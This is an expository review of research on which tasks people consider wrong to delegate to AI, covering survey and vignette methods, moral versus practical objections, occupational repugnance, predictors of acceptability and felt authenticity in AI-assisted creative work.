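# Which Tasks People Think Are Wrong to Hand to AI, and Why

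## What it means to hand a task to AI and to rule a task out

Many people who use AI chatbots every day avoid using them for some tasks, or do use them and feel guilty afterwards. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied these limits since the late 2010s. They began by asking which jobs people would trust machines to do, and turned to honesty, care and credit once chatbots could write a passable essay or love letter. Most participants have been British or American adults answering online questionnaires, so the findings describe those publics better than any other.

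A wedding speech brings out most of the distinctions that the research needs. Suppose a woman has to give a five-minute toast at her sister's wedding. She could prepare it in five ways:

1. *The corrected speech*: she writes it, and AI corrects the spelling.
2. *The brainstormed speech*: AI suggests ideas, and she writes it.
3. *The rewritten speech*: AI drafts it from her notes, and she rewrites the draft.
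4. *The undeclared speech*: AI writes all of it, and she says nothing about that.
5. *The declared speech*: AI writes all of it, and she tells the guests so.

The corrected and brainstormed speeches are examples of *assistance*, because she uses AI for part of the task and produces the substance herself. The undeclared and declared speeches are examples of *delegation*, because AI produces the substance. The rewritten speech could count as either, depending on how much of the draft survives and whether the substance of a toast is its stories or its sentences.

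People disagree in practice about what counts as handing a task to AI. InsideHook's *The “Agony” or ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sarah Roth, a 30-year-old from Minnesota who had the idea of giving her sister's wedding toast from the point of view of the sister's dog. ChatGPT turned the idea into a full speech, and Roth read out most of it verbatim. She maintains that "it was all my ideas first" and compares the chatbot to a professor friend who proofreads. When she admitted afterwards how she had written it, her sister confessed that she had organised her own vows with ChatGPT, while some others gave Roth "weird looks". David Murray, who runs the Professional Speechwriters Association, regards this use as cheating. He accepts AI for research and for finding weak spots in a speech, but thinks the point of asking relatives to speak is to have them think hard about the couple. By Roth's account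 ChatGPT only assisted her, because the ideas were hers, whereas Murray's view implies that she delegated the task, because he considers the thinking to be its substance.

Audiences don't seem to draw a sharp line between assistance and delegation either. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), readers' opinions of a writer fell on every measure as the AI's share of the text rose, so it is safer to treat the two as ends of a scale.

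Whether the guests know that AI helped is separate from how much it did. The declared and undeclared speeches can be identical word for word, so if guests react differently to them, the quality of the writing can't be the reason.

### Three questions about one speech

Someone who rules AI out for wedding speeches may mean that she would feel wrong using it, that she would think less of a speaker who did, or that society should not allow it. She can hold one of these views without the others. For example, she might be ashamed to read out a chatbot's toast, yet readily forgive a nervous cousin for doing so and see no reason for a rule against it.

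Studies often mix the three, partly because psychologists have used "moral judgment" to mean many things. Malle's (2021) review of the field, *Moral Judgments*, lists experiments that claim to measure it by asking how bad an act is, whether it is permissible or wrong, how much blame the person deserves, or how immoral the person is. Answers to these questions can differ, as in one experiment Malle describes, where people judged the theft of $1,000 worth of clothing by their mother, a classmate or a foreigner. Their closeness to the thief affected how bad they found the theft, but not how wrong they found it. People's answers differ again when they are asked what they would do themselves, so a person's own reluctance is poor evidence of what she would forbid to others.

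Studies of AI have found people both stricter and more lenient with themselves than with others. Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, asked a representative American sample about tools that alter a person's text, voice or video image. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants who considered their own use rated it slightly less acceptable (53) than other participants rated use by other people (58). But Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, found that Americans who imagined themselves as the writer were less likely to think a writer had to reveal AI use than those who imagined themselves as the reader. The first study was about using AI and the second about disclosing it, and people may well be stricter with themselves about use and more lenient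 with themselves about disclosure.

### How researchers gather the evidence

Much of the evidence comes from *vignette experiments*, in which people judge short written scenarios that differ in one detail, such as whether a speaker used AI. Researchers assign the versions at random, so they can attribute a difference in judgements to that detail, but they cannot tell from these judgements what the same people would do in real life.

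For example, Fang and colleagues had 727 participants each read one scenario, such as a cover letter, a tutorial or a piece of fiction, and answer yes or no when asked whether it was necessary to disclose the AI use. The scenarios varied four things that the five wedding speeches do not separate: whether the writer could have managed without AI, how much effort she put in, how firmly she steered the AI, and how directly its text went into the final version. Participants thought disclosure more necessary when the writer could not have replaced the AI's contribution and when its text went in almost unchanged. They disagreed about steering, with readers seeing more need for disclosure when the writer had let the AI lead and writers seeing slightly less. Effort made no detectable difference. Comparing only a corrected speech with an undeclared one would not have separated these influences.

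Such answers may not reliably predict what people do. For *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (2025), Kmetty and Stefkovics asked Hungarians in 2022 how willing they would be to donate their social media data to research under various conditions, and about nine months later invited the same people to do it. Of the 769 whom they could follow up, 62% consented and 21% completed the donation. Stated willingness and actual donation were only moderately related (0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1). But donating data takes effort, whereas using AI saves it, so people might say they would reject AI for a task like writing a wedding speech and then use it anyway.

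In *recall studies*, people describe something they did, such as a time they used AI and felt bad about it. These studies capture real events and feelings, but only those that people remember and are willing to share. *Surveys* can measure how common an opinion or habit is in a population if the sample is representative and people answer truthfully, but they seldom establish why people hold the opinion. *Interviews* bring out people's reasons in their own words, but they involve too few people to show how widespread those reasons are. In a *field experiment*, researchers change something in a real setting, such as whether buyers see an AI label, and observe what people do. This gives good evidence of behaviour in that setting but little evidence of the motives behind it.

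Truthful answers are hard to get on this topic because many people think AI use reflects badly on them. For *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas asked 338 university students about their own use and that of their peers. About 60% said they used AI, but the students estimated that about 90% of their peers did, according to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?*. Other students who were shown the result attributed it mostly to shame and the fear of looking incompetent. Some of the gap could instead come from students overestimating how much their peers use AI. Purcell and colleagues' participants also expected others to use AI tools far more than they would themselves.

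In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto used a *list experiment* to estimate AI cheating among Vietnamese undergraduates without relying on guesses about peers. Each person in a list experiment reports how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. Some lists include an extra statement about the sensitive behaviour, and the difference between the average counts gives an estimate of how common that behaviour is. The estimated rate of AI cheating was almost three times the rate students admitted to when asked directly.

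The way a study arranges its questions can also change the result. Purcell and colleagues first had 477 British participants rate both open and secret use of the same AI tools. On a five-point scale, open use averaged 3.4 and secret use 2.7. In the American study, each person rated only one of the two, and open use scored 57 out of 100 and secret use 54, a difference that chance could explain. The studies also differed in country, scale and some of the tools, so the arrangement of the questions may not explain the whole difference in results. Still, the most likely explanation is that people endorse openness when they are shown both options and give it much less thought otherwise. Wedding guests are like the American participants, because they hear one speech and have nothing to compare it with.

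### Reading the numbers

Most of these studies use *rating scales*, typically running from 1 to 5, 1 to 7 or 0 to 100. An average rating in the middle of the scale may mean that everyone is lukewarm, or that half the participants are appalled and the other half don't mind.

Researchers call a difference *statistically significant* when data like theirs would be unlikely if there were no real difference. That says nothing about how large the difference is, for which they report an *effect size*. The commonest for comparing two groups is Cohen's *d*, the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around the average. Take an invented case. Guests who hear nothing about AI rate a toast's sincerity at 5.0 out of 7, guests who learn that AI wrote it rate it at 4.25, and the standard deviation in both groups is 1.5. Then

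*d* = (5.0 − 4.25) / 1.5 = 0.5.

If the ratings follow a bell curve, the two groups' ratings overlap by about 80%. A randomly chosen guest who didn't know about the AI will give a higher rating than a randomly chosen guest who did about 64 times in 100. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed calling an effect of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but conceded that these values were "somewhat arbitrary". With a medium effect, many guests who learn about the AI still find the speech sincere.

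Published effects also tend to be too large, because researchers can try several analyses and journals prefer striking results. The main remedy is *preregistration*, in which researchers publish their design and analysis plan before they see any results and then report every analysis they planned. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, compared 900 effects from psychology papers that were not preregistered with 93 from papers that were. The median correlation, another measure of effect size, was 0.36 without preregistration and 0.16 with it. The preregistered studies were more often experiments, which may account for part of the gap, but a large effect from a single study without preregistration is probably overstated.

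*Mediation* is a statistical test of whether one measured factor accounts for the link between two others. Suppose a researcher finds that guests who learn of the AI think the speaker made less effort, that guests who see less effort find the toast less sincere, and that the difference in perceived effort accounts for much of the drop in sincerity. This doesn't show that perceived laziness caused the drop, because the experiment randomised only who learned about the AI. Guests who already found the toast hollow may have inferred that the speaker hadn't tried. As *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* explains, such a link between two measured factors remains a correlation even in a randomised experiment. To test whether perceived effort affects sincerity, the researcher would have to vary the effort too.

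### The first map of tasks

In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, two computer scientists made the first broad attempt to chart which tasks people would hand over. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, drew up a list of 100 tasks that ran from diagnosing cancer to brushing one's teeth. They recruited Americans on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and showed each of them one task. Participants chose between four arrangements: no AI, a human who leads with AI's help, an AI that leads with a human's help, and full automation. They also rated statements about four factors that Lubars and Tan expected to explain the choice:

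- *motivation*: whether the task is enjoyable or meaningful, worth mastering, and valuable;
- *difficulty*: the effort, expertise, creativity and social skill it takes;
- *risk*: how likely and how harmful a failure would be, and whether someone must answer for it;
- *trust*: whether the AI is able to do the task and would act in the person's interests, and whether it would need to explain itself.

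Half the participants imagined doing the task themselves, and the other half imagined asking a qualified person to do it. Lubars and Tan did not ask the second group about motivation.

Across the 992 usable answers, no task's average was closest to full automation, and the most popular arrangement was for a human to lead with AI's help. Among people who imagined doing the task themselves, willingness to delegate correlated most strongly with trust in the AI's ability (0.52). They were less willing to delegate tasks that required social skill (−0.30) or creativity (−0.22). Motivation had only a weak correlation, which was no longer statistically significant after Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests they had run.

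Individual tasks suggest that motivation matters more than this. Participants trusted AI about equally to read bedtime stories to their child and to schedule a business meeting, but on the four-step scale from no AI to full automation, they rated the stories 1.8 and the meeting 3.0. The stories scored far higher on motivation. Only about five people rated each task, so these comparisons illustrate the idea but don't test it. People also disagreed widely, and breaking up with a romantic partner was among the most disputed tasks.

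Researchers still build on the four factors. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) applies them to AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults and found that people wanted less automation where they feared it would make an activity less fulfilling.

Lubars and Tan's list included writing a birthday card to one's mother, but they did not ask participants whether they would tell her that AI had written it, or how she would feel if she found out. Their questionnaire mentioned other people only as those who benefit from a task or suffer when it fails, and a charming card from a chatbot would not count as a failure. They also could not tell from the answers why people held back tasks that need social skill. In 2019 a participant who wanted no AI near the birthday card may have expected a machine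 to write a clumsy one, a problem better software could fix, or may have thought that a mother's card should come from her child however well a machine could write.

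## Moral objections and practical ones

Objections to using AI for a task can be practical or moral. A *practical objection*, such as the worry that AI would write a clumsy birthday card for someone's mother, would end if AI did the task well, safely and cheaply. A *moral objection* is the belief that using AI for the task would be wrong even if the result were as good or better, for example because the card should come from her child.

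To tell moral objections from practical ones, researchers can ask whether people would still object if AI did the task better than a person and for less money. The question itself has to include that condition. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, measured principled opposition to autonomous weapons with three statements, including that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. But someone can agree with that statement while picturing a weapon that hits the wrong house. The study acknowledges that to detect opposition that depends on consequences, researchers would need questions that vary how well the weapons perform, how many civilians they harm and whether their use is legal.

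An objection that survives the test isn't always a moral one. A keen baker may not want a machine to make her bread, however good the loaf, but see nothing wrong with other people using one. Someone else may oppose automating a warehouse because the workers would lose their jobs, and cheaper AI makes that more likely. For some tasks, the condition is also hard to imagine. If a eulogy is good partly because a friend of the dead person wrote it, then "AI that writes better eulogies" is close to a contradiction, and people who reject AI eulogies may not accept the premise.

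### Which jobs people keep for humans

Friis and Riley (2025), in *Performance or Principle*, ran the test by surveying 2,357 American adults, with quotas to match the census, about 940 occupations. Each person rated a sample of occupations twice, first for AI as it was at the time and then for an imagined AI that outperformed human workers at lower cost. The 23,570 occupation ratings work out to ten occupations per person and about 25 people per occupation.

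Participants supported automating 30% of the occupations with existing AI and 58% with the imagined AI. They opposed automating another 12%, or roughly 113 occupations, with either AI because they found it morally repugnant. Friis and Riley developed a scale from 1 to 7 to measure this repugnance. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* explains that the scale is meant to capture the feeling that using AI somewhere is inherently wrong, whatever the benefits. Clergy (5.91) and childcare workers (5.86) scored near the top, as did couples and family therapists (5.64), administrative law judges (5.62) and athletes (5.52).

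File clerks scored 2.17 and transportation planners 2.38. Each occupation had so few raters that the order of clergy and childcare workers means little, but the gap between clergy and file clerks is too wide to be due to chance. Artists and funeral workers were also among the occupations people most wanted to reserve for humans, according to Allwork.Space's *Americans Support AI Taking 30% of Jobs, According to New Study* (2026).

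Friis and Riley found that participants at first resisted automating 70% of occupations, and still resisted 42% when AI was better and cheaper. So only about two in five of the resisted occupations became acceptable. This supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that, for most occupations, resistance is about performance and will fade as AI improves. Support may have grown for many of the other occupations, but something other than performance kept it from growing enough to make them acceptable.

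Repugnance explains only part of that. If people still resisted automating 42% of occupations even with better AI, and found it repugnant to automate 12%, then they resisted automating around 30% without finding it repugnant. Participants may have worried about unemployment, doubted that AI would ever be as good as they were asked to suppose, or wanted someone to blame when things went wrong. The worry about unemployment could well be moral, but it concerns what happens to the workers, and someone can hold it without thinking it wrong for a machine to do the work.

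Participants considered existing AI and superior AI one after the other, which may also have inflated the change by drawing attention to the difference between them. Purcell and colleagues' British participants similarly distinguished more sharply between open and secret AI use when they rated both. Friis and Riley's test would have been stricter if some people had rated only the superior AI.

People who object to an AI priest may still accept a priest who uses AI. Allwork.Space reports roughly 94% support for AI that assists a human worker. Occupations are bundles of tasks, so a view about an occupation may not apply to every task in it. A parish priest keeps accounts and sends out newsletters as well as visiting dying people. Similarly, people who would happily automate most of an office manager's work might still want a human to write to a bereaved colleague.

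Public resistance to AI also affects fairness, because the jobs where people resist it tend to pay more and disproportionately employ white and female workers. Friis and Riley therefore expect the resistance to reinforce economic and racial inequality while partly reducing inequality between men and women. It does not protect file clerks, who may need their wages as much as therapists do.

### Opponents whom no benefit would persuade

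In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, psychologists led by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello studied people who object to AI rather than particular jobs. They asked whether opponents of AI see it as a moral issue, as many opponents of genetically modified food do. They first analysed 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that moral language was about as common in coverage of AI as in coverage of vaccines and genetically modified organisms. Its use in AI headlines rose sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Headlines are better evidence of how newspapers frame a subject than of what readers believe, so the surveys that followed matter more.

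Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Depending on the use, between 6% and 44% opposed it outright, so opponents were a minority every time. Most of these opponents showed three signs of a moral conviction:

- *consequence insensitivity*: they would oppose the use however large the benefits and small the risks;
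- *quantity insensitivity*: they thought a little of it as wrong as a lot;
- *universalism*: they thought it wrong everywhere, including in places where people accept it.

The first sign is a stricter version of the performance test, because it removes the risks as well as improving the results. An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reported that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for three of the four uses (art, companionship and legal AI). Even if every opponent had done so, people with a moral objection would still have been a minority for each use.

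Answers about the different uses were also correlated. People who moralized AI art more than most tended to moralize AI lawyers more too, and the statistical model that best fitted the answers had a single underlying attitude. This is compatible with Friis and Riley's finding of strong objections to AI in some jobs and hardly any in others, because a general attitude to AI can help explain who objects even if the nature of the task also helps explain what they object to. Suppose that, on a scale of disapproval from 1 to 7, Ann gives AI companions a 6 and AI legal tools a 4, while Ben gives them a 4 and a 2. Ann disapproves of both uses more than Ben does, as a single attitude would predict, but both of them disapprove of companions more than legal tools.

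It's harder to learn people's reasons by asking for them. The participants who moralized AI typically defended their position in practical terms. Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues concluded, in the earlier version, that moral attitudes come first and the arguments about risks and benefits later. Their data fit that explanation, but people may also hold both kinds of objection and mention the one that strangers are more likely to accept. Someone who thinks AI art is wrong can also sincerely think it is ugly. In either case, a person who complains about errors may still object after the errors are gone.

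The attitude also predicted behaviour. The researchers gave participants a task in which using AI was to their advantage, 75 and 573 days after the surveys. People who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used AI 42% less. This is a correlation, so other differences between participants, such as their skill with AI, could explain some of the gap. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the survey answers were insincere.

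Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's co-authors, considers such moralizing a failure of judgement. It leads people to "treat an empirical question as a settled verdict", he said in his 2026 Heterodox Academy talk, *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* That is a fair criticism of a person who says AI gives bad legal advice and won't look at how good the advice is, but a poor one of someone who thinks an apology must come from the person who did the harm. Her objection doesn't depend on how well AI writes, so evidence that it writes beautifully gives her no reason to change her mind. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) accepts that a principled rejection of AI could be reasonable, but asks whether it is, given what is known about AI and about how people come to moralize things.

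### Five qualities that predict acceptability

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to find out what moral objections to AI are about. In a pilot study, 120 Americans judged 88 uses of AI against twelve possible considerations. The researchers kept the five that best predicted how acceptable a use was: whether it is risky, benefits someone, is dishonest, is unnatural, or reduces accountability.

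The main study had 589 participants, representative of the United States in sex, age and political affiliation, and covered 100 uses of AI. Half the uses were personal and half organisational, and 20 of the 100 were ways of treating an AI, such as thanking or insulting it. Each participant saw 12 uses, ticked which of the five qualities applied to each, and later rated how acceptable each was from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons scored lowest, at 1.31, and thanking an AI assistant scored highest, at 6.01.

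Eriksson and colleagues then tested how well the ticks predicted the ratings. For each of the 100 uses, they estimated from the other 99 how much each quality mattered, then predicted that use's average rating. The predictions accounted for 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability, far above the 50% target they had set in advance. Risk and benefit alone accounted for 69.6%, so the other three qualities, which have little to do with how well AI performs, improved the predictions a good deal.

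These figures concern averages, and individuals are much less predictable. Differences between the uses accounted for only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings. The rest came from differences between people and from chance.

For the 40 personal uses, excluding those about how to treat an AI, the formula is

acceptability = 3.90 − 1.04 × risk + 2.72 × benefit − 1.16 × dishonesty − 1.59 × unnaturalness − 0.11 × reduced accountability,

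where each quality is the share of participants who ticked it. Take relying on AI for spiritual guidance, the personal use closest to the work of Friis and Riley's clergy. Of the participants who saw it, 33% called it risky, 27% thought it benefited someone, 12% called it dishonest, 73% unnatural, and 20% thought it reduced accountability. That gives

3.90 − 0.34 + 0.73 − 0.14 − 1.16 − 0.02 = 2.97.

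The observed average was 3.03. Spiritual guidance was one of the 40 uses from which the researchers estimated the formula, so the match slightly overstates the formula's accuracy, but it still shows why the rating is low. The formula predicts about 5.6 for using AI to plan social events, which participants rated 5.67. Benefit accounts for about 1.4 of the 2.6 points between the two predictions, and unnaturalness for about 1.0. People do find AI spiritual guidance unnatural, but their doubt that it does anyone any good lowers its rating more.

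If 83% of people saw a benefit in AI spiritual guidance, the highest share for any personal use, the formula would give it a score of 4.5, slightly above the middle of the scale. But Friis and Riley's participants still rejected AI clergy when they imagined it outperforming humans. Their answers deserve more weight, because the formula describes differences between uses and can't establish what would happen if one use became more beneficial. Uses that seemed more unnatural also tended to seem less beneficial (the correlation was −0.62), so people who find an AI confessor unnatural may never see a benefit in it.

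#### The worry about circularity

The same participants ticked the qualities and rated acceptability, so the prediction could be partly circular. Someone may tick "risky", "dishonest" and "unnatural" for an AI romance because she already dislikes the idea, in which case her ticks and her rating would both measure that dislike.

An invented example shows how this could mislead. Suppose that, for each of two uses of AI, 90% of the people who reject the use call it unnatural, and 30% of those who accept it do. If 80% of people reject the first use and 20% reject the second, 78% of everyone will call the first unnatural and 42% will call the second unnatural. The first use looks far more unnatural only because more people reject it.

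Eriksson and colleagues corrected for this by calculating the share of ticks separately among people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, and giving both groups equal weight. In the example, both uses would then score 60%. With the corrected measures, the five qualities predicted 46.6% of the variation in acceptability, about half the original figure.

The correction may be too harsh. If many people oppose a use because it strikes them as unnatural, equal weighting removes some of that influence along with the circular part. The five qualities therefore probably matter more than the 46.6% figure suggests, but less than the 91.4% figure does. The two groups also showed real agreement about which uses were riskier (a correlation of 0.69), more dishonest (0.59) and more unnatural (0.55). They agreed much less about which were beneficial (0.20). Benefit is therefore the quality most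 likely to reflect what people had already decided, and it has the largest weight in the formula for personal uses.

To settle this, researchers would have to vary the qualities themselves, for instance by telling some participants that a dating profile is accurate and others that the same profile is embellished.

People who had used AI more were also somewhat more accepting of its uses overall (a correlation of 0.22). For personal uses, the typical correlation between having tried a use and accepting it was 0.34, and the uses that most people had tried were generally the most accepted. People who had tried a use also saw it as more beneficial and less dishonest, risky and unnatural. All the answers came from a single survey, so it is unclear whether using AI softened people's objections or people tried it because they had none.

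### Writing, study and relationships

The ratings of individual uses show that people's objections vary by task. The table gives the average acceptability of uses that involve writing, study or relationships, and the percentage of participants who ticked each of three of the qualities.

| Use of AI | Acceptability (1–7) | Beneficial | Dishonest | Unnatural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Writing** | | | | |
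| Helping with office tasks such as drafting emails | 5.88 | 76% | 8% | 8% |
| Improving one's style in all personal communications | 5.21 | 75% | 20% | 18% |
| Replying automatically to social invitations and messages | 4.43 | 56% | 29% | 24% |
| Making a dating profile more attractive or successful | 3.23 | 48% | 84% | 35% |
| **Study** | | | | |
| Designing curricula for schools | 4.26 | 51% | 12% | 35% |
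| Giving lectures in place of a teacher, as a robot | 3.72 | 53% | 8% | 58% |
| Grading student work without human review | 3.23 | 44% | 33% | 25% |
| Choosing one's thesis topic | 2.99 | 33% | 61% | 13% |
| **Relationships** | | | | |
| Planning social events | 5.67 | 78% | 3% | 9% |
| Giving emotional support in a crisis | 4.25 | 62% | 4% | 58% |
| Helping to resolve personal conflicts | 3.79 | 46% | 21% | 31% |
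| Giving relationship advice that one follows without asking a human | 3.52 | 22% | 21% | 47% |
| Finding and selecting a partner, with no other help | 2.65 | 26% | 29% | 61% |
| Deciding which friends to keep | 2.21 | 11% | 34% | 80% |
| Having a romantic relationship with a voice or text AI | 2.11 | 23% | 19% | 91% |
| Justifying a decision, such as a break-up, by citing AI advice | 2.08 | 5% | 45% | 67% |

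People rated writing tasks lower the more AI took over a personal exchange. They rated improving the style of a message (assistance) higher than letting AI reply to friends (delegation). They rated the dating profile much lower because they saw it as deceptive (84% called it dishonest). Better AI would not solve this, because a more convincing profile would mislead people more effectively.

Most participants also thought choosing a thesis topic with AI was dishonest, though hardly any found it unnatural. They were far more likely to call using AI for friendship and romance unnatural than dishonest. The most common complaint about citing AI to justify a break-up was that it reduces accountability; 81% chose this, the highest share for any of the 100 uses. A person who says "my AI recommended it" avoids responsibility for a decision she made herself.

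People will accept something they find unnatural if they think it helps. More than half called it unnatural to rely on AI for emotional support in a crisis, but 62% saw a benefit, and the average rating was slightly favourable. Using an AI psychologist as one's main source of mental health support scored lower (3.14), and 81% thought it risky. Friis and Riley's participants ranked marriage and family therapist among the most repugnant jobs to give to AI, so objections to AI therapy are probably a mixture of moral and practical ones. Safer systems would answer only some of them.

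None of the 100 uses was a love letter, an apology or a student essay. Eriksson and colleagues left out academic dishonesty because it is a moral concern whether or not AI is involved. That makes sense for a study of concerns specific to AI, but it means we can learn little from their ratings about *ghostwriting*, which is presenting words written by someone or something else as one's own.

### What people would hand over themselves

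Judging other people's occupations is different from deciding about one's own work. Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked American workers about 844 tasks from their own jobs. For 46.1% of the tasks, workers were on average positive about having AI automate them, even after being prompted to consider losing their jobs or enjoying their work less.

The workers' reservations were largely practical. Stanford HAI's *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 45% of the 1,500 workers surveyed doubted the accuracy and reliability of AI, 23% feared job losses and 16% worried about a lack of human oversight. Doubts about accuracy are the most likely of these to have faded since the survey, because AI has improved so much. Many workers were also especially uneasy about AI taking over creative tasks or communication with clients and vendors.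 Doubts about reliability could explain this too, but working with clients may require personal attention that working on a spreadsheet doesn't.

Wheeler and colleagues extended the question to everyday life with 45 scenarios in nine areas, including travel, health, creative work and personal finance. Each participant had used AI before and considered one scenario from every area. Participants wanted less automation where they feared losing fulfilment, and more where they trusted the AI, had already used it for the task or expected to save money. Privacy worries made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors. Many participants were content for AI to do much of the work as long as a human could oversee it or had the final say.

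Better AI performance wouldn't remove the fear of losing fulfilment, since a machine that paints better watercolours doesn't give its owner the pleasure of painting. But this fear isn't necessarily a moral objection. A painter may think her hobby would be pointless if AI did it for her, without believing it would be wrong for her or anyone else to let it.

Wheeler and colleagues' participants were most willing to delegate tasks in two areas, communication and travel. This need not contradict the dislike of AI-written love letters, because communication covers messages with very different purposes. Most everyday messages exist to get something done, whereas a love letter is a *socio-relational task*, one meant to maintain a relationship. An average across five communication scenarios cannot show how people would feel about delegating a love letter. Eriksson and colleagues' ratings vary widely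 within communication, from 5.88 for help with office tasks such as emails to 3.23 for an improved dating profile.

The two studies also measured different things. Wheeler and colleagues asked people how much they wanted to automate, which concerns their own convenience and enjoyment as much as right and wrong. A man might be glad to have AI write all his messages and still be hurt to learn that his wife had used it for hers.

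Wheeler and colleagues open their paper with an invented character, Maya, who approves an AI agent's reply to her landlord with a tap but hesitates when it offers to turn notes in her therapy journal into a full entry. The landlord wants an answer and has little reason to care who worded it. The recipient of a love letter usually does care, because the letter is supposed to express the sender's feelings.

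## Authenticity and creative work

People often expect a song or a painting, like a love letter, to express its maker's feelings. *Felt authenticity* is a person's sense that what they made expresses who they are, and *perceived authenticity* is an audience's judgement that it does. A songwriter may feel that a ballad she wrote with a chatbot captures her divorce exactly, while listeners who learn about the chatbot dismiss it as fake. Her fans may also find a song she dashed off for money deeply personal.

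Both differ from originality, which is how new a work is, and from quality. Suppose a man asks an image generator for a picture of his grandmother's kitchen. Even if the picture is beautiful, original and legally his, he may feel that it isn't his expression, because he didn't choose the light or the crockery. A better generator wouldn't change that. Like the baker who wants to make her own bread, he may still see nothing wrong with other people using AI.

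### How makers feel about work they made with AI

Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, ran what they believe are the first quantitative studies of felt authenticity among people who create with AI. The three studies had 651 participants, all of whom used AI at least twice a week. Each participant described two of their past creative works, one made alone and one made with AI, and answered the same questions about both. Most had written something or made visual art, and most had not been paid for it.

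One scale measured how authentic people had felt while creating, with statements such as "I felt authentic". Among 201 Americans in the first study, the average was 6.14 out of 7 for work made alone and 4.95 for work made with AI. The gap was almost the same in the second study, which was preregistered and had 250 British participants (6.21 against 4.97). If the differences between each person's two scores follow a bell curve, roughly three quarters of the Americans and four fifths of the British participants felt more authentic when they worked alone. The averages for AI-assisted work were still above the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant felt more authentic than inauthentic even when using AI.

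A second scale measured whether people saw themselves in the result, which isn't quite the same as feeling like themselves at work. It included statements such as "This creation reflects who I am" and comes closer to felt authenticity as defined here. Its averages fell by a similar amount (from 5.77 to 4.45 in the first study and from 5.43 to 4.15 in the second). However, the British participants rated the quality of their AI-assisted work only slightly lower, at 4.92 against 5.38.

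They also remembered feeling less inspired and proud, and slightly more guilty, ashamed and disgusted. On a scale where 1 means "very slightly or not at all", guilt rose from 1.48 to 2.16 in the first study and from 1.41 to 1.84 in the second. Shame rose less. Disgust, which only the second study measured separately, rose from 1.29 to 1.57. Most participants barely felt these emotions, so "existential ick", Carson and colleagues' name for them, is a strong term.

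#### Love as an explanation

To explain the gap in authenticity, Carson and colleagues turned to research on the *handmade effect*, in which shoppers find handmade goods more attractive than machine-made ones, apparently because they believe the maker's love has gone into them. The second and third studies therefore asked people how much love and effort had gone into their works, how unique and how good the works were, and how much they would sell for. Love differed most in the second study, averaging 5.60 for work made alone and 3.92 for work made with AI.

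A mediation analysis then divided the authenticity gap, in points on the seven-point scale, between the five factors:

| Factor | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| Love | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Effort | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Quality | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Uniqueness | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Price | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Not accounted for | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Whole gap | 1.25 | 0.84 |

Love accounted for about 41% of the gap in the second study and 52% in the third. The only other statistically significant contributions came from effort and quality, both in the second study. The paper's summary of the second study gives love's share as over half, but that figure comes from an analysis that leaves out the other four factors.

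The third study, with 200 Americans, also tested whether love causes felt authenticity. After people had described the work they made alone, half read a passage about the passion in creating and wrote about the parts they had felt passionate about. The other half read that creating can be routine and wrote about the parts they had felt indifferent about. The two groups gave similar answers. Love averaged 5.97 in the first group and 5.64 in the second, authenticity averaged 6.19 and 6.10, and chance could explain both differences.

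Carson and colleagues suggest that people's love for their own work may be hard to change in this way, and note that the scores were already close to the top of the scale. Love for AI-assisted works averaged 4.69, so trying to increase it would have left more room for change. As it is, loving a work may make people feel authentic, or people may come to love works that feel like theirs. Ratings of love and authenticity could also both express the same fondness.

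#### Works that people chose themselves

A more serious limitation is that participants chose when to use AI. A woman might sew a quilt for her newborn niece by hand and use AI to design a flyer for a garage sale. The flyer would mean less to her than the quilt even if she had designed it alone. In the second study, 59 of the works made alone were crafts, hobby projects or DIY, compared with 25 of those made with AI. People may also have recalled their proudest solo work but their most recent work with a chatbot.

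The British participants who gave AI a more central role felt less authentic, but the correlation was only −0.13. One would expect a stronger correlation if AI itself lowered felt authenticity. Carson and colleagues take the weak correlation to mean that any use of AI dampens the feeling, but it is equally consistent with people turning to AI for projects they care less about.

They studied remembered works because they doubted that a short task in an experiment would mean enough to people. That worry is reasonable, but researchers could let people choose a project they care about and then randomly assign some of them to make it with AI. So far, the studies show that regular AI users in two countries where AI is unpopular feel less connected to the things they made with it, but not how much of this AI causes.

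### How audiences react to the label

Experiments on audiences avoid this problem by showing everyone the same work and changing only what they are told about its origin. In *Humans versus AI* (2023), people rated paintings lower when the label credited AI, especially on profundity and worth, but their judgements of surface qualities hardly changed. In the four experiments in *Defending humankind* (2023), with 1,708 participants, people considered the same artwork less creative and felt less awe when they thought AI had made it.

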